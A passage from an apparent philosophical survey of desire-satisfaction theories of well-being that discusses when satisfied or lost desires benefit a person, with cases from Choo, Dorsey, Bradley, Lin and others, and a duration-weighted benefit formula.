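Atemporalism avoids the question of timing, but it conflicts with a lot of ordinary thought. People ask each other how their week went, and Ronald Reagan asked American voters in 1980 whether they were better off than four years earlier. Bradley adds an argument from equality, which compares two societies whose members all have equally good lives overall. In one, everyone does equally well every day, while in the other, half the people are miserable on any given day and the rest are doing extremely well. The societies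 seem importantly different, but an atemporalist can't describe this as a difference in how well people are doing on a given day. In *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, a later reply to Bramble, Bradley argues that Bramble's main argument against good and bad times fails.

One compromise is to say that a satisfied desire's benefit has a date if the desire and its object overlap in time, and otherwise has none. Dorsey thinks this is only slightly better than full atemporalism, because so many desires concern other times that a large share of benefits would still have no date. Bradley makes the similar point that someone could have an excellent life that contained no good moments.

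### Helen and Gary

Choo supports his view with a pair of cases. At university, Helen loves singing karaoke with her friends. She sings well but doesn't care whether she does. A few years later she loses interest and stops going. At fifty she takes up singing again, very seriously this time, and wants to sing well. She looks at old pictures of herself at karaoke and wants to have sung well on all those occasions, though she doesn't know whether she did. Choo thinks that having sung well is good for Helen at fifty, when she has the desire. It can't have benefited her at university, because she didn't care about it then.

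At twenty-one, Gary loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan one day. He joins a Japanese company, hoping it will send him there. By his late twenties he has lost interest in the culture and no longer wants to live in Japan, although he has nothing against it. When he is thirty, the company posts him to Japan for two years. Choo thinks that living there does not in itself make Gary better off. It doesn't benefit him at thirty, because he no longer wants it, and it can't have benefited him at twenty-one, because he wasn't living there yet.

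The time-of-desire view, the later-time view and Choo's own view all match Choo's intuition about Helen. Only Choo's view and the overlap requirement match his intuition about Gary, provided that Gary's wish wasn't conditional on his still having it at thirty. So only Choo's view matches both intuitions.

He admits that not everyone shares these two intuitions, though both were common among the people he asked, at least those with some sympathy for desire theories. He also notes that philosophers who write on the subject typically report an intuition about past-directed desires or about future-directed ones, but not both. So the published support for his two verdicts comes mostly from philosophers who each endorse only one of them.

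The case of Helen seems the weaker of the two. Singing well might have been good for her only because of what it led to at the time. To rule this out, Choo holds her youthful singing fixed and compares a life in which she wants at fifty to have sung well with a life in which she doesn't. He judges that she does better with the desire. But this comparison tests whether it is good to acquire a desire that is already satisfied, which people might doubt for reasons unrelated to time. A fairer test would give Helen the desire in both lives and vary how well she sang, while somehow keeping the effects of her singing the same. It is less obvious there that the Helen who sang badly, and who will never find out, is worse off at fifty.

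In response to the point about ignorance, Choo says that desire satisfactionists usually accept that people can be benefited or harmed without noticing. If you want nobody to spy on you, being spied on seems bad for you even if you never find out. This is a reasonable reply to most desire satisfactionists, but Forrester and Heathwood both require some awareness or belief, and Choo sets their theories aside.

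### Resonance at the time of the benefit

Choo knows that the cases won't convince everyone, so he also argues from two general principles. One, which he takes from Dorsey, is *synchronic resonance*: a person benefits at a time only if she has the relevant desire at that time. It closely resembles the dated resonance constraint Forrester relies on.

Dorsey's argument for it starts from the familiar complaint that objective-list theories let something be good for a person who doesn't care about it. If the astronaut benefits from her job at thirty-five, when she has no interest in it, then a desire theory is open to the same complaint. One could reply that the job does connect with something she once wanted. But Dorsey thinks that if we are going to assign benefits to times, it would be strange to choose times when the person is alienated from them.

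Chappell (2013), in *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking for whose sake the desired event is desirable. If a person benefits at a particular time, the recipient is the person as she is at that time. The astronaut's career then seems clearly desirable for the sake of the child who wanted it, because the adult doesn't want it at all. Chappell isn't convinced that benefits need dates, however. In a comment on the post, Dorsey agrees that this argument works against the time-of-object view but points out that it doesn't rule out the overlap requirement. A defender of that requirement can agree that any dated benefit must go to the person as she is when she has the desire, and add that she must also have its object at that time.

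Lin objects to synchronic resonance by constructing a parallel principle, on which nobody benefits at any time from an event unless she wants it when it occurs. If this principle is true, so is the overlap requirement. Dorsey has to reject the parallel principle because he thinks the astronaut's childhood desire counts, yet he claims to respect the resonance constraint. Lin infers that one can likewise respect the constraint without accepting synchronic resonance.

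According to Choo, the two principles don't have the same support. The resonance constraint expresses a worry about goods that alienate the person who has them, and a benefit at a time when she is indifferent to it would be such a good. The parallel principle concerns when the desired event happens. At twenty-one, Gary can find the prospect of living in Japan as attractive as anything in his present life, so it resonates with him then, even though it is nine years away.

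Choo seems right that synchronic resonance is closer to the original worry. But Lin has a point, because the undated constraint doesn't entail either principle, and how far to strengthen it is a matter of judgement. Bradley strengthens it further than Choo does. He thinks something is good for a person at a time only if it both resonates with her and obtains at that time, which leads directly to the overlap requirement.

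### Waiting until all the conditions are met

The other principle, which Choo calls *all-conditions-met*, comes from Lin. It holds that a person receives a benefit at a time only if all the necessary conditions for receiving it have been met by then. A condition that was met earlier still counts, even if it no longer holds. Lin regards this as a special case of a general principle about states of affairs. A baby who will one day have a child is not yet a parent. Choo gives the example of an academic who doesn't have tenure now, though her university will approve her application next month.

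Lin also argues from chance, as Forcehimes reports. If someone is receiving a benefit now, the chance that she is receiving it is 1, so the chance that all the conditions for it are met at some time must also be 1. But if the future is open, the chance that the girl will become an astronaut is less than 1 throughout her childhood, so she can't be benefiting yet. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the future is already settled.

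All-conditions-met counts heavily against the time-of-desire view, but Bruckner argues that the view can satisfy it. He treats the object of the desire as dated. If Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and it is already true that she will be, then both conditions are met in 2025. He points out that later events often settle the status of earlier ones. For example, a shooting counts as a killing only if the victim dies, which may happen later.

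Choo replies that if we may replace "she is pregnant" with "it is true that she will be pregnant", we may do the same for her desire. In 1999 it was true that Eve would want in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and that she would be pregnant then. So her desire would have been satisfied in 1999, before she formed it, which is absurd. Anyone who allows the replacement for the object but not for the desire needs to explain why. Dorsey could answer that synchronic resonance explains it, since someone can't benefit before she has the desire but can benefit before its object obtains. But he would then be using the principle favoured by defenders of the time-of-desire view to decide how to interpret the other principle.

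Bruckner's example of the shooting shows that a later event can change how we should describe an earlier one, but it doesn't settle whether a later event can change how well someone was doing earlier. If a woman buys a lottery ticket on Tuesday and wins on Friday, she was already holding the winning ticket on Tuesday, but she wasn't yet rich. On the time-of-desire view, benefiting is like holding the winning ticket. The all-conditions-met view seems plausible because most people think of benefiting as more like being rich.

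Bruckner also argues from the case of Lenny, who wants a long kiss. If he gets the whole kiss, he was getting what he wanted from the start, but if someone interrupts it halfway, he never was. So what happens later can affect how Lenny was doing earlier. Bruckner applies the same reasoning to Paul, who spends all day wanting to submit a paper by six o'clock and submits it in time. According to Bruckner, Paul was already benefiting in the morning. Bradley answers that Paul wasn't getting anything he wanted in the morning. Lenny has at least got part of what he wants during the first half of the kiss. This difference seems important, and the astronaut's childhood resembles Paul's morning.

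Dorsey raises a different objection to all-conditions-met, which is that it makes Gary benefit from living in Japan at thirty, when he is indifferent to it. Both conditions have been met by then, since he did want to live there and now does. Choo points out that all-conditions-met states only a necessary condition for benefiting, so it doesn't imply that Gary benefits at thirty. But Dorsey's worry still applies to anyone who assumes that Gary must benefit at some time, because the principle excludes every time before he moves to Japan and synchronic resonance excludes every time after he lost interest.

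The time-of-desire view satisfies only synchronic resonance, the later-time view satisfies only all-conditions-met, and the time-of-object view satisfies neither. The overlap requirement and Choo's view satisfy both principles. Purves claims that fusion does too, but Choo denies that Gary wants to live in Japan *at* the fusion of twenty-one and thirty. If a spectator enjoyed only the first half of a football match, it doesn't follow that she enjoyed herself at the time made up of both halves. And if the attitudes a person has in the parts of a fusion carry over to the fusion, then at the fused time Gary both wants and doesn't want to live in Japan.

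The two principles are only about timing, so they don't settle whether Gary benefits. He might benefit at no particular time. Choo rejects this possibility, partly because it would be odd for a dated desire and a dated event to produce an undated benefit, and partly because Gary intuitively doesn't benefit at all. So the argument from the principles partly depends on the intuition it was supposed to support.

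The overlap requirement itself can also yield Choo's results, given certain assumptions about tensed objects. At fifty, Helen wants it to be the case that she sang well, and at fifty it is the case. If the future is open, it isn't yet the case at twenty-one that Gary will live in Japan. On this reading, Helen's desire overlaps with its object and Gary's doesn't. Choo would object to this reading because he thinks people usually want the event itself, not the truth of a proposition about it. But it suggests that his dispute with defenders of the overlap requirement is partly about whether Helen wants the singing or the fact that she sang.

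### The size of a benefit

The later-time and time-of-object views have trouble with how much a satisfied desire benefits someone, as well as when. On Forrester's standard benefit function, the astronaut's benefit at thirty-five is zero because she no longer has the desire. Both views imply that she is benefiting then, so they are inconsistent with the function. Forrester thinks we should keep the function and give up the views.

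A defender of the later-time view could instead let the size of the benefit depend on how strong the desire was while the person had it. Forcehimes examines two ways of doing this. In his example, you want your country to hold the most Olympic gold medals of all time. The desire has strength 12 from Monday to Wednesday, then you get bored of the Olympics. Your country takes the lead on Tuesday and loses it for good at the end of Friday. According to Lin, a benefit begins once the desire and its object have both occurred, and continues as long as either lasts. You therefore benefit from Tuesday to Friday.

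If the strength of the desire fixes the *total* benefit, we can divide 12 by four days, which gives 3 a day. But suppose you die at the end of Wednesday. Lin doesn't want the dead to benefit, so he adds that a person must exist at a time to benefit then. The total is now spread over two days, so you get 6 each on Tuesday and Wednesday. Nothing else about those two days has changed, and it is hard to believe that your death doubled the benefit you received on Tuesday.

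If the strength of the desire fixes the benefit for each *day*, you get 12 on every day from Tuesday to Friday, and your death doesn't change Tuesday's benefit. But then weak desires can bring enormous benefits. Forcehimes imagines a five-year-old who reads a book on space travel and forms a desire, at strength 1, that we are not alone in the universe. If we aren't alone, and she keeps this desire until she dies at seventy-five, she gains more than 25,000 units. In a variant, she loses interest the next day and is indifferent for the rest of her life. Lin's rule still gives her the benefit every day until her death, because there are still other beings in the universe, so the total stays the same. One day of mild curiosity can't plausibly be worth that much. A defender might try some formula between these two, but would have to explain how a desire keeps producing welfare after it has gone.

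The time-of-desire view avoids this problem because it implies that a benefit never outlasts the desire. Forrester's case against it has the same structure as the case of a man who longs for snow in summer and sunshine in winter, but gets snow in winter and sunshine in summer. On the time-of-desire view, he benefits all year round. It would hardly console him to learn that he is benefiting today from weather that will arrive when he no longer wants it. The later-time view does no better, because it implies that he benefits in winter from snow he has stopped wanting.

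Dorsey can give a fairly good answer. A man who longs in July for snow presumably wants it to snow in July, and that desire is frustrated. If he doesn't mind when it snows, he gets what he wanted when it snows in January. The case therefore works only against someone who counts a desire for snow now as satisfied by snow at another time. It doesn't affect desires that are explicitly about the future, such as Gary's.

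### From distance in space to distance in time

The main argument for allowing benefits without overlap is an analogy with space. Desire satisfactionists think that distant events can benefit people. Dorsey describes a father who wants to be a good parent and whose efforts help his children succeed, though he never learns of it. He thinks this *distance allowance*, as he calls it, is one reason to prefer a desire theory to the view that only experiences can be good for us. Purves, in a passage that Choo quotes, asks "why should temporal distance matter?" If a satisfied desire can benefit someone who never experiences its object, it is unclear why she must still have the desire when the object obtains.

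Choo thinks this version of the argument mixes up distance with lack of experience, and he offers a cleaner one. Suppose he is in Singapore while his wife, an astronaut, is on the moon, and he wants her not to cheat on him. If she does, that is bad for him, even though it happens nearly 400,000 kilometres away. Since location in space makes no difference, location in time shouldn't either.

Bradley used to accept an argument like this but now rejects it, because we have a concept of how well someone is doing *at a time* but not *at a place*. Nobody says "I am well off here", except perhaps about a part of the body. If someone asks how things are going for you now, it isn't arbitrary to consider only what is happening now.

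Choo replies that Bradley conflates the question of when a person benefits with the question of whether she can benefit from something that happens at another time. That we can ask when someone benefits doesn't imply that only simultaneous events can benefit her. Choo is right, but this weakens Bradley's explanation without restoring the analogy, since space and time may differ in other relevant ways. Choo's own view also implies that Gary doesn't benefit, even though his desire and its object are separated only in time. Choo attributes this to the two principles, not to the distance itself. But a defender of the overlap requirement can similarly say that Helen doesn't benefit because she never has what she wants while she wants it, however long or short the gap is.

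Bradley raises another problem case for both views. You want the Yankees to win the World Series, and they win it in October, but you are stuck in Antarctica and don't know what month it is. On Choo's view, you benefit from their win if it is November but not if it is September. Under the overlap requirement, you benefit only if it is October. It seems strange that the date should matter so much when your state of mind is the same. On the time-of-desire view the month makes no difference, but Bradley rejects that view because of what it implies about the astronaut's childhood. He suspects that how someone is doing at a time depends on whether she is enjoying something then, which would mean abandoning desire satisfactionism.

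### When the act ends the desire

These views can all give the same answer about the ten-day example, in which each day's desire was about that same day. They differ when an act ends a desire about the future. Suppose that for 1,000 days the novelist wants, at strength 6, to finish her book. The next day she finishes it and immediately stops caring about it completely. She lives for another 10,000 days. Instead of finishing the book, she could take a pill that day that deletes the desire.

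On the time-of-desire view, finishing the book gives her 6 units on each of the 1,000 days, or 6,000 in all. If she takes the pill, she gets nothing for those days, or −6,000 if frustrated desires count against her. The view therefore clearly distinguishes the desire-ending act from deletion, which the overlap requirement could not do, and it gives her no benefit after she has stopped caring.

The drawback is that what she does on the last day determines how good the previous 1,000 days were. Bradley asks whether anyone would say that the future astronaut had a wonderful childhood because she got the job decades later. He also describes Kate, a pianist who gives up her September evenings to practise for a concert at the end of the month. If the concert benefits her in early September, it is hard to see how she was sacrificing anything then. Dorsey answers that Kate does give up things that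 would have been good for her, such as evenings with friends. Whether early September was worse for her overall depends on whether she wanted those things more than she wanted the concert to go well. He adds that anyone who objects that September felt like a slog to her is assuming that only experience matters.

Dorsey's reply is reasonable, but the view has stranger results when the event that frustrates a desire also ends it. He considers a thirty-year-old who wants not to get Alzheimer's disease and who will die at eighty. In one life he gets the disease at fifty and loses the desire, and in another this happens at seventy-nine. Counting this desire alone, he has 20 years of frustration in the first life and 49 in the second, so early onset is better for him. Dorsey points out that almost anyone would also want to be ill for as short a time as possible, and would have many frustrated desires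 during the illness. That probably explains why late onset is better overall. But he accepts that, if we could set these other desires aside, the life with early onset would be better in one respect, and many people won't accept that conclusion.

Another difficulty is what the novelist has reason to do. Dorsey discusses someone who yesterday strongly wanted to play the organ today, but who now very slightly prefers not to. On the time-of-desire view, playing would benefit him yesterday more than it would harm him today, yet it would be absurd for him to play for that reason. Dorsey suggests that prudence may be concerned only with present and future benefits. He compares this case to that of someone with a time machine who could send a joke book to his twelve-year-old self, who would laugh harder at it than he would now. If we care more about our future than our past, it is rational for him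 to keep the book, even though his life as a whole will then contain less pleasure.

This solves the problem with the organ but creates one for the novelist. On the first day, the benefits of finishing the book are all present or future, and they total 6,000 units. When she starts work on the 1,000th day, 5,994 of those units are in the past, and on Dorsey's suggestion they no longer give her any reason to finish. Her reason to finish would shrink every day, until she might as well take the pill if the last chapter is tedious. So the time-of-desire view implies that finishing is better for her life as a whole, but with this restriction on prudence it can't explain why she should finish once she has nearly done so. Dorsey neither accepts nor rejects the bias towards the future, and without it he would have to say that the man should play the organ.

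On the later-time and time-of-object views, the novelist benefits after she finishes. On Forcehimes's two ways of measuring the benefit, she gets either 6 units in total, spread over the rest of her life, or 6 units a day for 10,000 days, which is 60,000. These views also distinguish finishing from taking the pill, but only by counting a benefit to someone who no longer cares. Likewise, the woman with the haircutting machine would benefit from it for as long as she owned it, even if she never took it out of the box.

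The time-of-object view also lets people benefit before birth and after death. If you want humans to reach Mars and they get there in 2400, you benefit in 2400. Lin blocks this by requiring that the person exist at the time, but Bradley thinks he has no good reason to. Suppose you want rhinos to exist, but then one scares away your dog and you stop caring whether they do. On the later-time view, you keep benefiting from their existence until you die. If you can benefit without caring about rhinos, or even knowing whether there are any, it is unclear why you need to be alive to benefit.

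On the fusion view, finishing the book benefits the novelist, but neither while she was writing nor afterwards. An atemporalist can also say that it benefits her, but at no particular time. Both views can therefore rank finishing the book above deleting it without implying that her past became better retroactively. But both also imply that there was no day on which finishing the book made things go better for her.

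None of these views distinguishes the novelist from the buyer of the haircutting machine. Both women want something, get it, and stop wanting it at that moment, so a rule based only on when the desire and its object occur must treat them alike. If finishing the book was good for the novelist and getting the machine did nothing for the buyer, the difference must come from something other than timing.

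On Choo's view, the novelist does not benefit from finishing the book, because her desire was future-directed and was gone once the book was finished. Finishing the book and taking the pill are therefore equally good for her, as they are under the overlap requirement. Dorsey would object that a great many of our desires are about the future, so a desire theory ought to count them. Choo replies that the number of desires of a given kind is irrelevant. If everyone took a drug that made them care very little about the present, their few desires about the present would still matter. That seems right, but the objection does not rest only on numbers. People organise years of their lives around future-directed desires, and it is surprising that satisfying one should count for nothing just because the desire ended when it was satisfied.

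Choo's view can count satisfied past-directed desires as benefits, which the overlap requirement can't do, at least if overlap means that the desire must coincide with the desired event. Years after finishing a book, the novelist may no longer want to finish it but may want to have written it. That desire is satisfied, so on Choo's view she benefits for as long as she has it. The buyer presumably never comes to want to have bought the machine. But past-directed desires are very easy to satisfy, since a person can come to want almost anything she knows has happened. If Helen wore a green coat at university and could bring herself to want to have worn it, then on Choo's view she would be better off for wanting this.

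## Whether a desire counts after it has been lost

The novelist and the buyer of the haircutting machine both stop wanting something at the moment they get it, but they may have wanted it under different conditions. If someone had asked the buyer, while she was waiting, whether she wanted the machine to come even if she had no interest in it by then, she would surely have said no. The novelist might well say she wants to finish her book even if she stops caring about it as soon as it is done. So perhaps the buyer never got what she wanted, because she wanted the machine only if she would still want it when it came.

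In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit described some desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". One of his examples, reported in Shaw's *Desire and Satisfaction* (2019), is a passing desire to swim when the moon rises. Parfit thought such a desire can obviously be ignored once it has passed. If most desires are conditional in this way, desire satisfactionists can easily answer many cases of lost desire, whatever they think about timing. If the desire is lost before its object arrives, its condition fails, and the person hasn't got what she wanted.

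The condition has to specify how long the desire must last. A thirsty man presumably requires only that his thirst last until he drinks. If he also required it to last afterwards, no drink could satisfy him. People who want to own something usually want it on condition that they will go on caring about it for a while, but people who want to complete something often set no such condition. This would explain why the machine seems worthless to the buyer and the finished book doesn't seem worthless to the novelist.

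### Frustrated or cancelled

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued in 2008 that a person can fail to get what she wanted without her desire being frustrated. This matters for the buyer because most desire satisfactionists count a frustrated desire as bad for the person who has it. In Shaw's reconstruction of their argument, Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and eats anyway so as not to offend his host. The standard definition implies that his desire to eat is satisfied, since he eats. If he instead goes to bed without eating, it implies that his desire is frustrated. Both results seem wrong, and McDaniel and Bradley conclude that some desires are neither satisfied nor frustrated, but cancelled.

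On their account, a desire relates a person to two propositions, its object and the condition on which she wants it. Chappell's *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) explains this through their comparison with a conditional bet. If the condition isn't met, the bet is off and nobody wins or loses. Similarly, a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas loses nothing when Santa doesn't have one, because her desire is conditional on Santa existing.

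How much harm someone does by removing a desire depends partly on whether the removal frustrates the desire or cancels it. Suppose the novelist has wanted to finish her book for 1,000 days, at strength 6. With one page to go, somebody slips her a pill that erases the desire, so she never finishes. On the time-of-desire view, with frustrations counting against her, those days are worth 6,000 if her desire is satisfied, −6,000 if it is frustrated, and zero if it is cancelled. The effect of the pill then depends on whether she would have finished without it.

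| Status of the erased desire | If she would have finished | If she would never have finished |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 12,000 worse off | No difference |
| Cancelled | 6,000 worse off | 6,000 better off |

Cancelling a desire isn't bad for her in itself, but the pill may still harm her by depriving her of a benefit she would otherwise have had. If she was never going to finish, though, the pill helps her, much as calling off a bet helps a gambler who is about to lose it. Defenders of the overlap requirement hardly need the distinction for desires about the future, since they already give such a desire no weight if the person no longer has it when its object is due.

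It is also easy to mistake an unconditional desire for a conditional one. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that someone's ordinary desire for Bob to be happy is conditional on Bob's happiness not requiring a billion deaths. Chappell objects that he would still want Bob to be happy, and would lament it if Bob weren't, but would want even more to avoid the deaths, so the stronger desire would outweigh the first without cancelling it. Bradley agreed in a comment on the post.

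Chappell's other example is a person who wants tea only if there is sugar. Her desire is more plausibly for tea with sugar, so it is thwarted if there is no sugar. Desires about one's own future desires can be thwarted in the same way. Someone who takes up the cello may want to play it and love it for the rest of his life. If he is bored within a year, he has failed to get something he wanted, and it would be odd to tell him that his desire was merely cancelled. Likewise, if the buyer of the machine hoped to become an enthusiastic owner, her loss of interest frustrated that hope. Chappell distinguishes the two kinds of case by asking whether lacking the thing is in some sense bad from the person's own perspective.

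### Ending a desire by satisfying it

Shaw doubts that Tom's case requires a third category. He says that when people call a desire satisfied, they can mean either that its object obtains or that the desire has ended in the normal way, as hunger ends when someone eats her fill. Tom's hunger was already over when he ate, so eating couldn't end it. This is why it sounds wrong to say that the meal satisfied his desire, even though he did eat.

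In the case where Tom goes to bed, Shaw replies that Tom's desire really was unsatisfied, and that "frustrated" is the right word if it means only that. He may be right about the word. But we still need to know whether going to bed without dinner made Tom worse off once he had stopped wanting it, and it is hard to believe that it did. If Tom's desire is unsatisfied but has no bearing on his welfare, it is in effect cancelled.

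Shaw's second sense of satisfaction creates a problem for anyone who infers from the end of a desire that the person didn't get what she wanted. A desire can end because the person got what she wanted, as it does for the man drinking from the clean river. But ending a desire isn't enough to satisfy it, as Wittgenstein pointed out against Bertrand Russell. A meal and a desire-erasing pill both end hunger, but only the meal satisfies it. Likewise, if a punch in the stomach takes away my appetite for an apple, it doesn't follow that I wanted the punch.

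One could try to extend Shaw's idea to the novelist. A desire to finish a book seems to end in the normal way when the book is finished, whereas a desire to own a machine doesn't seem to end in the normal way when the machine is unpacked. But Shaw applies the idea to appetites, where biology helps to settle what is normal, and he doesn't offer it as a theory of welfare. Nothing comparable settles what is normal for desires about books or household gadgets. Frequency can't settle it, because if Heathwood is right that most desires created by advertising vanish when the product arrives, the buyer's desire also ended in the usual way.

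### Ideals

Some desires clearly aren't conditional on the person still having them later. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) accepts that many people want to be married only if they will still want it, but thinks that personal ideals are different. He wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then. Becoming dishonest wouldn't cancel his earlier desire, since that is what he wanted to avoid. In *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, Choo gives the example of wanting to take care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he wants to then.

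Other cases are harder to classify. Parfit treated a child's desire to become a poet as unconditional, but a child's desire to become a fireman is usually taken to lapse if he grows out of it. The child himself probably has no opinion about what should happen if he loses interest. In *theorizing about desire* (2008), Chappell discusses Liz Harman's suggestion that the fireman desire is unconditional and the child just hasn't thought it through. He replies that treating it as conditional explains why the grown man is no worse off for having become something else. This is a reasonable way to choose between theories of desire, but it can't support the claim that lost desires don't count, because it assumes that claim.

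Shaw also worries that if a conditional desire is one whose object a person wants only as long as she has the desire, then every desire is conditional, because nobody wants anything at a time when she doesn't want it. He suggests that Parfit's distinction is really about reasons. Once someone has lost the desire to swim, it gives nobody a reason to get her into the water. But if Alice wanted David Bowie's "Heroes" played at her funeral, her executor still has some reason to play it.

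If Shaw is right, calling a lost desire conditional doesn't explain why it no longer counts, because "conditional" just means that the desire stops counting once it is lost. McDaniel and Bradley can avoid this result because, on their account, the desire includes the condition from the start, as a second proposition alongside its object, and one could in principle discover it by asking the person. But the condition has to mention the desire itself, which has the same condition, so they need a rather complicated analysis to avoid circularity.

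People want to care for their wives, leave money to charity and be honest whatever they may later feel, but largely for the sake of others or because they think these things are right. It isn't obvious that satisfying such desires benefits the person who has them, even if she never loses them. The desires that most clearly concern a person's own good, such as the desire for an ice cream this afternoon, tend to be conditional. Health is an exception, and the novelist's book may be another. So the reply covers more of the desires relevant to welfare than a list of counterexamples suggests, but not all of them.

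### Choo's dilemma

Choo argues that lost desires about the future bring no benefit, whether or not they were conditional on their own persistence. If all such desires are conditional in this way, they are never satisfied once lost, so nobody benefits. If some are unconditional, we can stipulate that Gary wanted at twenty-one to live in Japan even if he later lost interest. Choo thinks Gary still doesn't seem to benefit from living there at thirty, when he is indifferent to it.

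The first half of the argument is sound, but Choo is wrong to claim that it favours his view over its rivals. On the later-time view, for example, a person benefits from *satisfied* desires. If a lost desire can't be satisfied, defenders of that view will agree with Choo that Gary doesn't benefit.

The second half depends on an intuition that is not very reliable here. Few people want to live abroad regardless of how they will feel about it, so the stipulation is hard to keep in mind. Bykvist's example of a desire to be healthy is more realistic, but many people think health is good for everyone. If a man who once wanted lifelong health stays healthy after he has stopped caring about it, they will think this is good for him simply for that reason.

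A fairer test needs an object with no value of its own. A student might resolve never to wear a tie and want this to hold whatever he later thinks. By fifty he no longer cares about ties, but he works somewhere with no dress code and never happens to wear one. It is hard to see how this makes his life better. The example supports Choo, at least for desires that fade into indifference long before the relevant time. It is weaker evidence about the novelist, whose desire lasts until she succeeds.

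### The case for past desires and the case against

Anyone who gives past desires no weight needs a reason that doesn't also exclude desires that should count. R. M. Hare sorted preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. A *now-for-now* preference is about the time when the person has it, and a *now-for-then* preference is about some other time. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen uses a version of these terms to ask how much weight a utilitarian should give to a person's past preference about what is now the present.

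Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks a preference can still be satisfied after the person has lost it. One might object that satisfaction is a relation between a preference and its object, so the preference must still exist to be satisfied. But people say they want to give money to Oxfam later on, even if by then they have become too selfish to want to, and it is clear what would satisfy that preference. Deathbed wishes would also be pointless if they couldn't be satisfied after the person had died.

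A utilitarian could instead say that satisfying a preference is valuable only because of the pleasure of experiencing it. Past preferences would then no longer count, but neither would many present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he will know about it. If only the pleasure of finding out has value, satisfying this preference has no value until he learns that they are happy.

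But giving past preferences full weight also has implausible implications. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines a man deciding whether to sell the house he inherited from his parents. He doesn't mind either way, but his sister, who used to be strongly opposed to selling, has recently become mildly in favour. If only strength matters, he should keep the house even though his sister now prefers that he sell it. In a more extreme case, one must choose between a world of people enjoying the experiences they want and an empty world that contains everything its dead inhabitants had wanted. On this view, one should choose the empty world if the dead wanted these things strongly enough.

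One could discount the sister's old preference because she has changed her mind, rather than merely because it is past. This would mean ignoring preferences a person has given up while respecting those she held to the end, such as a dying person's wish for a particular song. Forgetting also differs from giving up a desire. As Mariqueo-Russell points out, someone who forgets to pay off her credit card still wants to avoid the fine. The hard cases are those like Gary's, in which a person has neither rejected his old desire nor kept it.

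Mariqueo-Russell cites Bykvist's earlier work on past preferences for the view that satisfying a lost desire doesn't in itself make anyone better off. Choo cites it in connection with the widespread belief that we should respect the wishes of the dead. The view and the belief are compatible if our reasons to honour a will don't depend on benefiting the person who wrote it.

Choo argues that a person's welfare can't depend on whether her wishes are fulfilled after she dies. After her death there is nobody to benefit, and before it the event hasn't happened yet. He mentions Dorsey's suggestion that friendship, not welfare, explains why such wishes matter. This is plausible for a friend's funeral, but it is less clear how it would cover a stranger's will. Much of the appeal of counting past desires comes from examples about what other people owe someone, and these are weak evidence about how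 well her life went.

### Fleeting and long-standing desires

Even if a desire has to last until it is satisfied, its history may affect how much the person benefits. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom asks how the length of time someone holds a preference should affect the weight of satisfying it. Mariqueo-Russell uses the name "simple concurrentism" for the view that duration has no effect, because only the desire's strength when it is satisfied matters. He argues that this view gives too much weight to fleeting desires and too little to long-standing ones. In a fit of road rage, a driver may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than a writer wants to finish her book on the day she finishes it. Simple concurrentism then implies that the driver benefits more from shouting than the writer does from finishing. It also implies that the writer loses most of her benefit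 if her enthusiasm dips just before the last sentence.

A concurrentist might reply that the driver's desire only feels strong. Mariqueo-Russell agrees that feelings are a poor guide to a desire's strength. Someone trying to quit smoking may feel a craving more vividly than her stronger desire to stay off cigarettes. But this reply can't cover every case, since some fleeting desires really are strong and some lifelong ones fluctuate.

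His repair, as mentioned earlier, is to count the desire's average strength, $\bar{S}$, and the time $T$ for which the person has held it. Each additional day adds less than the one before:

$$B = \bar{S} \times g(T)$$

He doesn't commit himself to a particular function $g$, but we can use the square root of the number of days as an illustration. Satisfying the novelist's desire, which she has held at strength 6 for 1,000 days, is then worth about 190, while satisfying a one-day craving of strength 10 is worth 10. If her desire drops to strength 1 on the last day, her benefit hardly changes. This is a clear improvement on simple concurrentism, under which satisfying the craving is worth 10 and finishing the book is worth only 6, or 1 if her desire has dropped by then.

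One problem with this repair is that delaying a desire's satisfaction can increase the benefit. If the novelist puts off the last page for another 1,000 days and still wants to finish, her benefit rises from 190 to about 268. Mariqueo-Russell replies that delay often frustrates other desires, as when a thirsty person has to endure the discomfort of waiting. He also thinks delay sometimes does make success more valuable, for instance when climbing Everest grows from a whim into a life's goal. That is reasonable for Everest, but a writer who delays finishing a nearly complete manuscript just to benefit more from finishing it seems to be making a mistake.

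Mariqueo-Russell also considers two desires, one that triples in strength before it is satisfied and another that starts strong and falls to a third of its original strength. On his view, they bring equal benefits if they last equally long and have the same average strength. Some people think the rising desire should count for more. He suspects they are responding to how much better its satisfaction would feel. Desire satisfactionists can count that feeling separately if the person also wants to feel that way.

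A different remedy is to count only what a person values, meaning that she has a favourable attitude towards it and stably identifies with that attitude. Jason Raibley defends a theory of this kind. It would probably exclude the driver's urge to shout and include the novelist's ambition. But babies and many animals can't identify with their attitudes, so the theory needs another source of welfare for them. Mariqueo-Russell thinks his own adjustment achieves most of the same advantages more simply.

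Whether one combines this adjustment with the overlap requirement matters a great deal for a lifelong desire that ends at the moment of success. Without the requirement, the novelist gets her full 190 whether she stops caring as she writes the last word or a week before. But then Ellie's teenage wish for a rock band at her fiftieth birthday counts again. On the square-root formula, counting in months, her desire for rock is worth about 101, against 20 for easy listening and not being miserable at her own party. Capping the effect of time would help only if 407 months of wanting something counted for less than four times as much as one month, and then a lifelong ambition would count for little more than one held for a summer.

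Ellie's wish for rock may have been conditional on its own persistence, in which case it was cancelled when she went off rock. But a sixteen-year-old can also want the band to play even if she later comes to prefer easy listening. If Ellie wanted that, her wish would be as unconditional as Bykvist's wish to be honest, and her friends would still be wrong to book the band for her own good. Mariqueo-Russell needs the overlap requirement to reach this verdict without relying on what she had in mind at sixteen. Under that requirement, the novelist keeps the full benefit only if her desire overlaps, however briefly, with the book's completion.

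## Preferences that depend on which life is led

Ellie would have stopped liking rock whatever her friends booked, but someone who chooses a career or a spouse is often also choosing what she will want afterwards. In such cases, the person's desires depend on which life she leads and also change over time.

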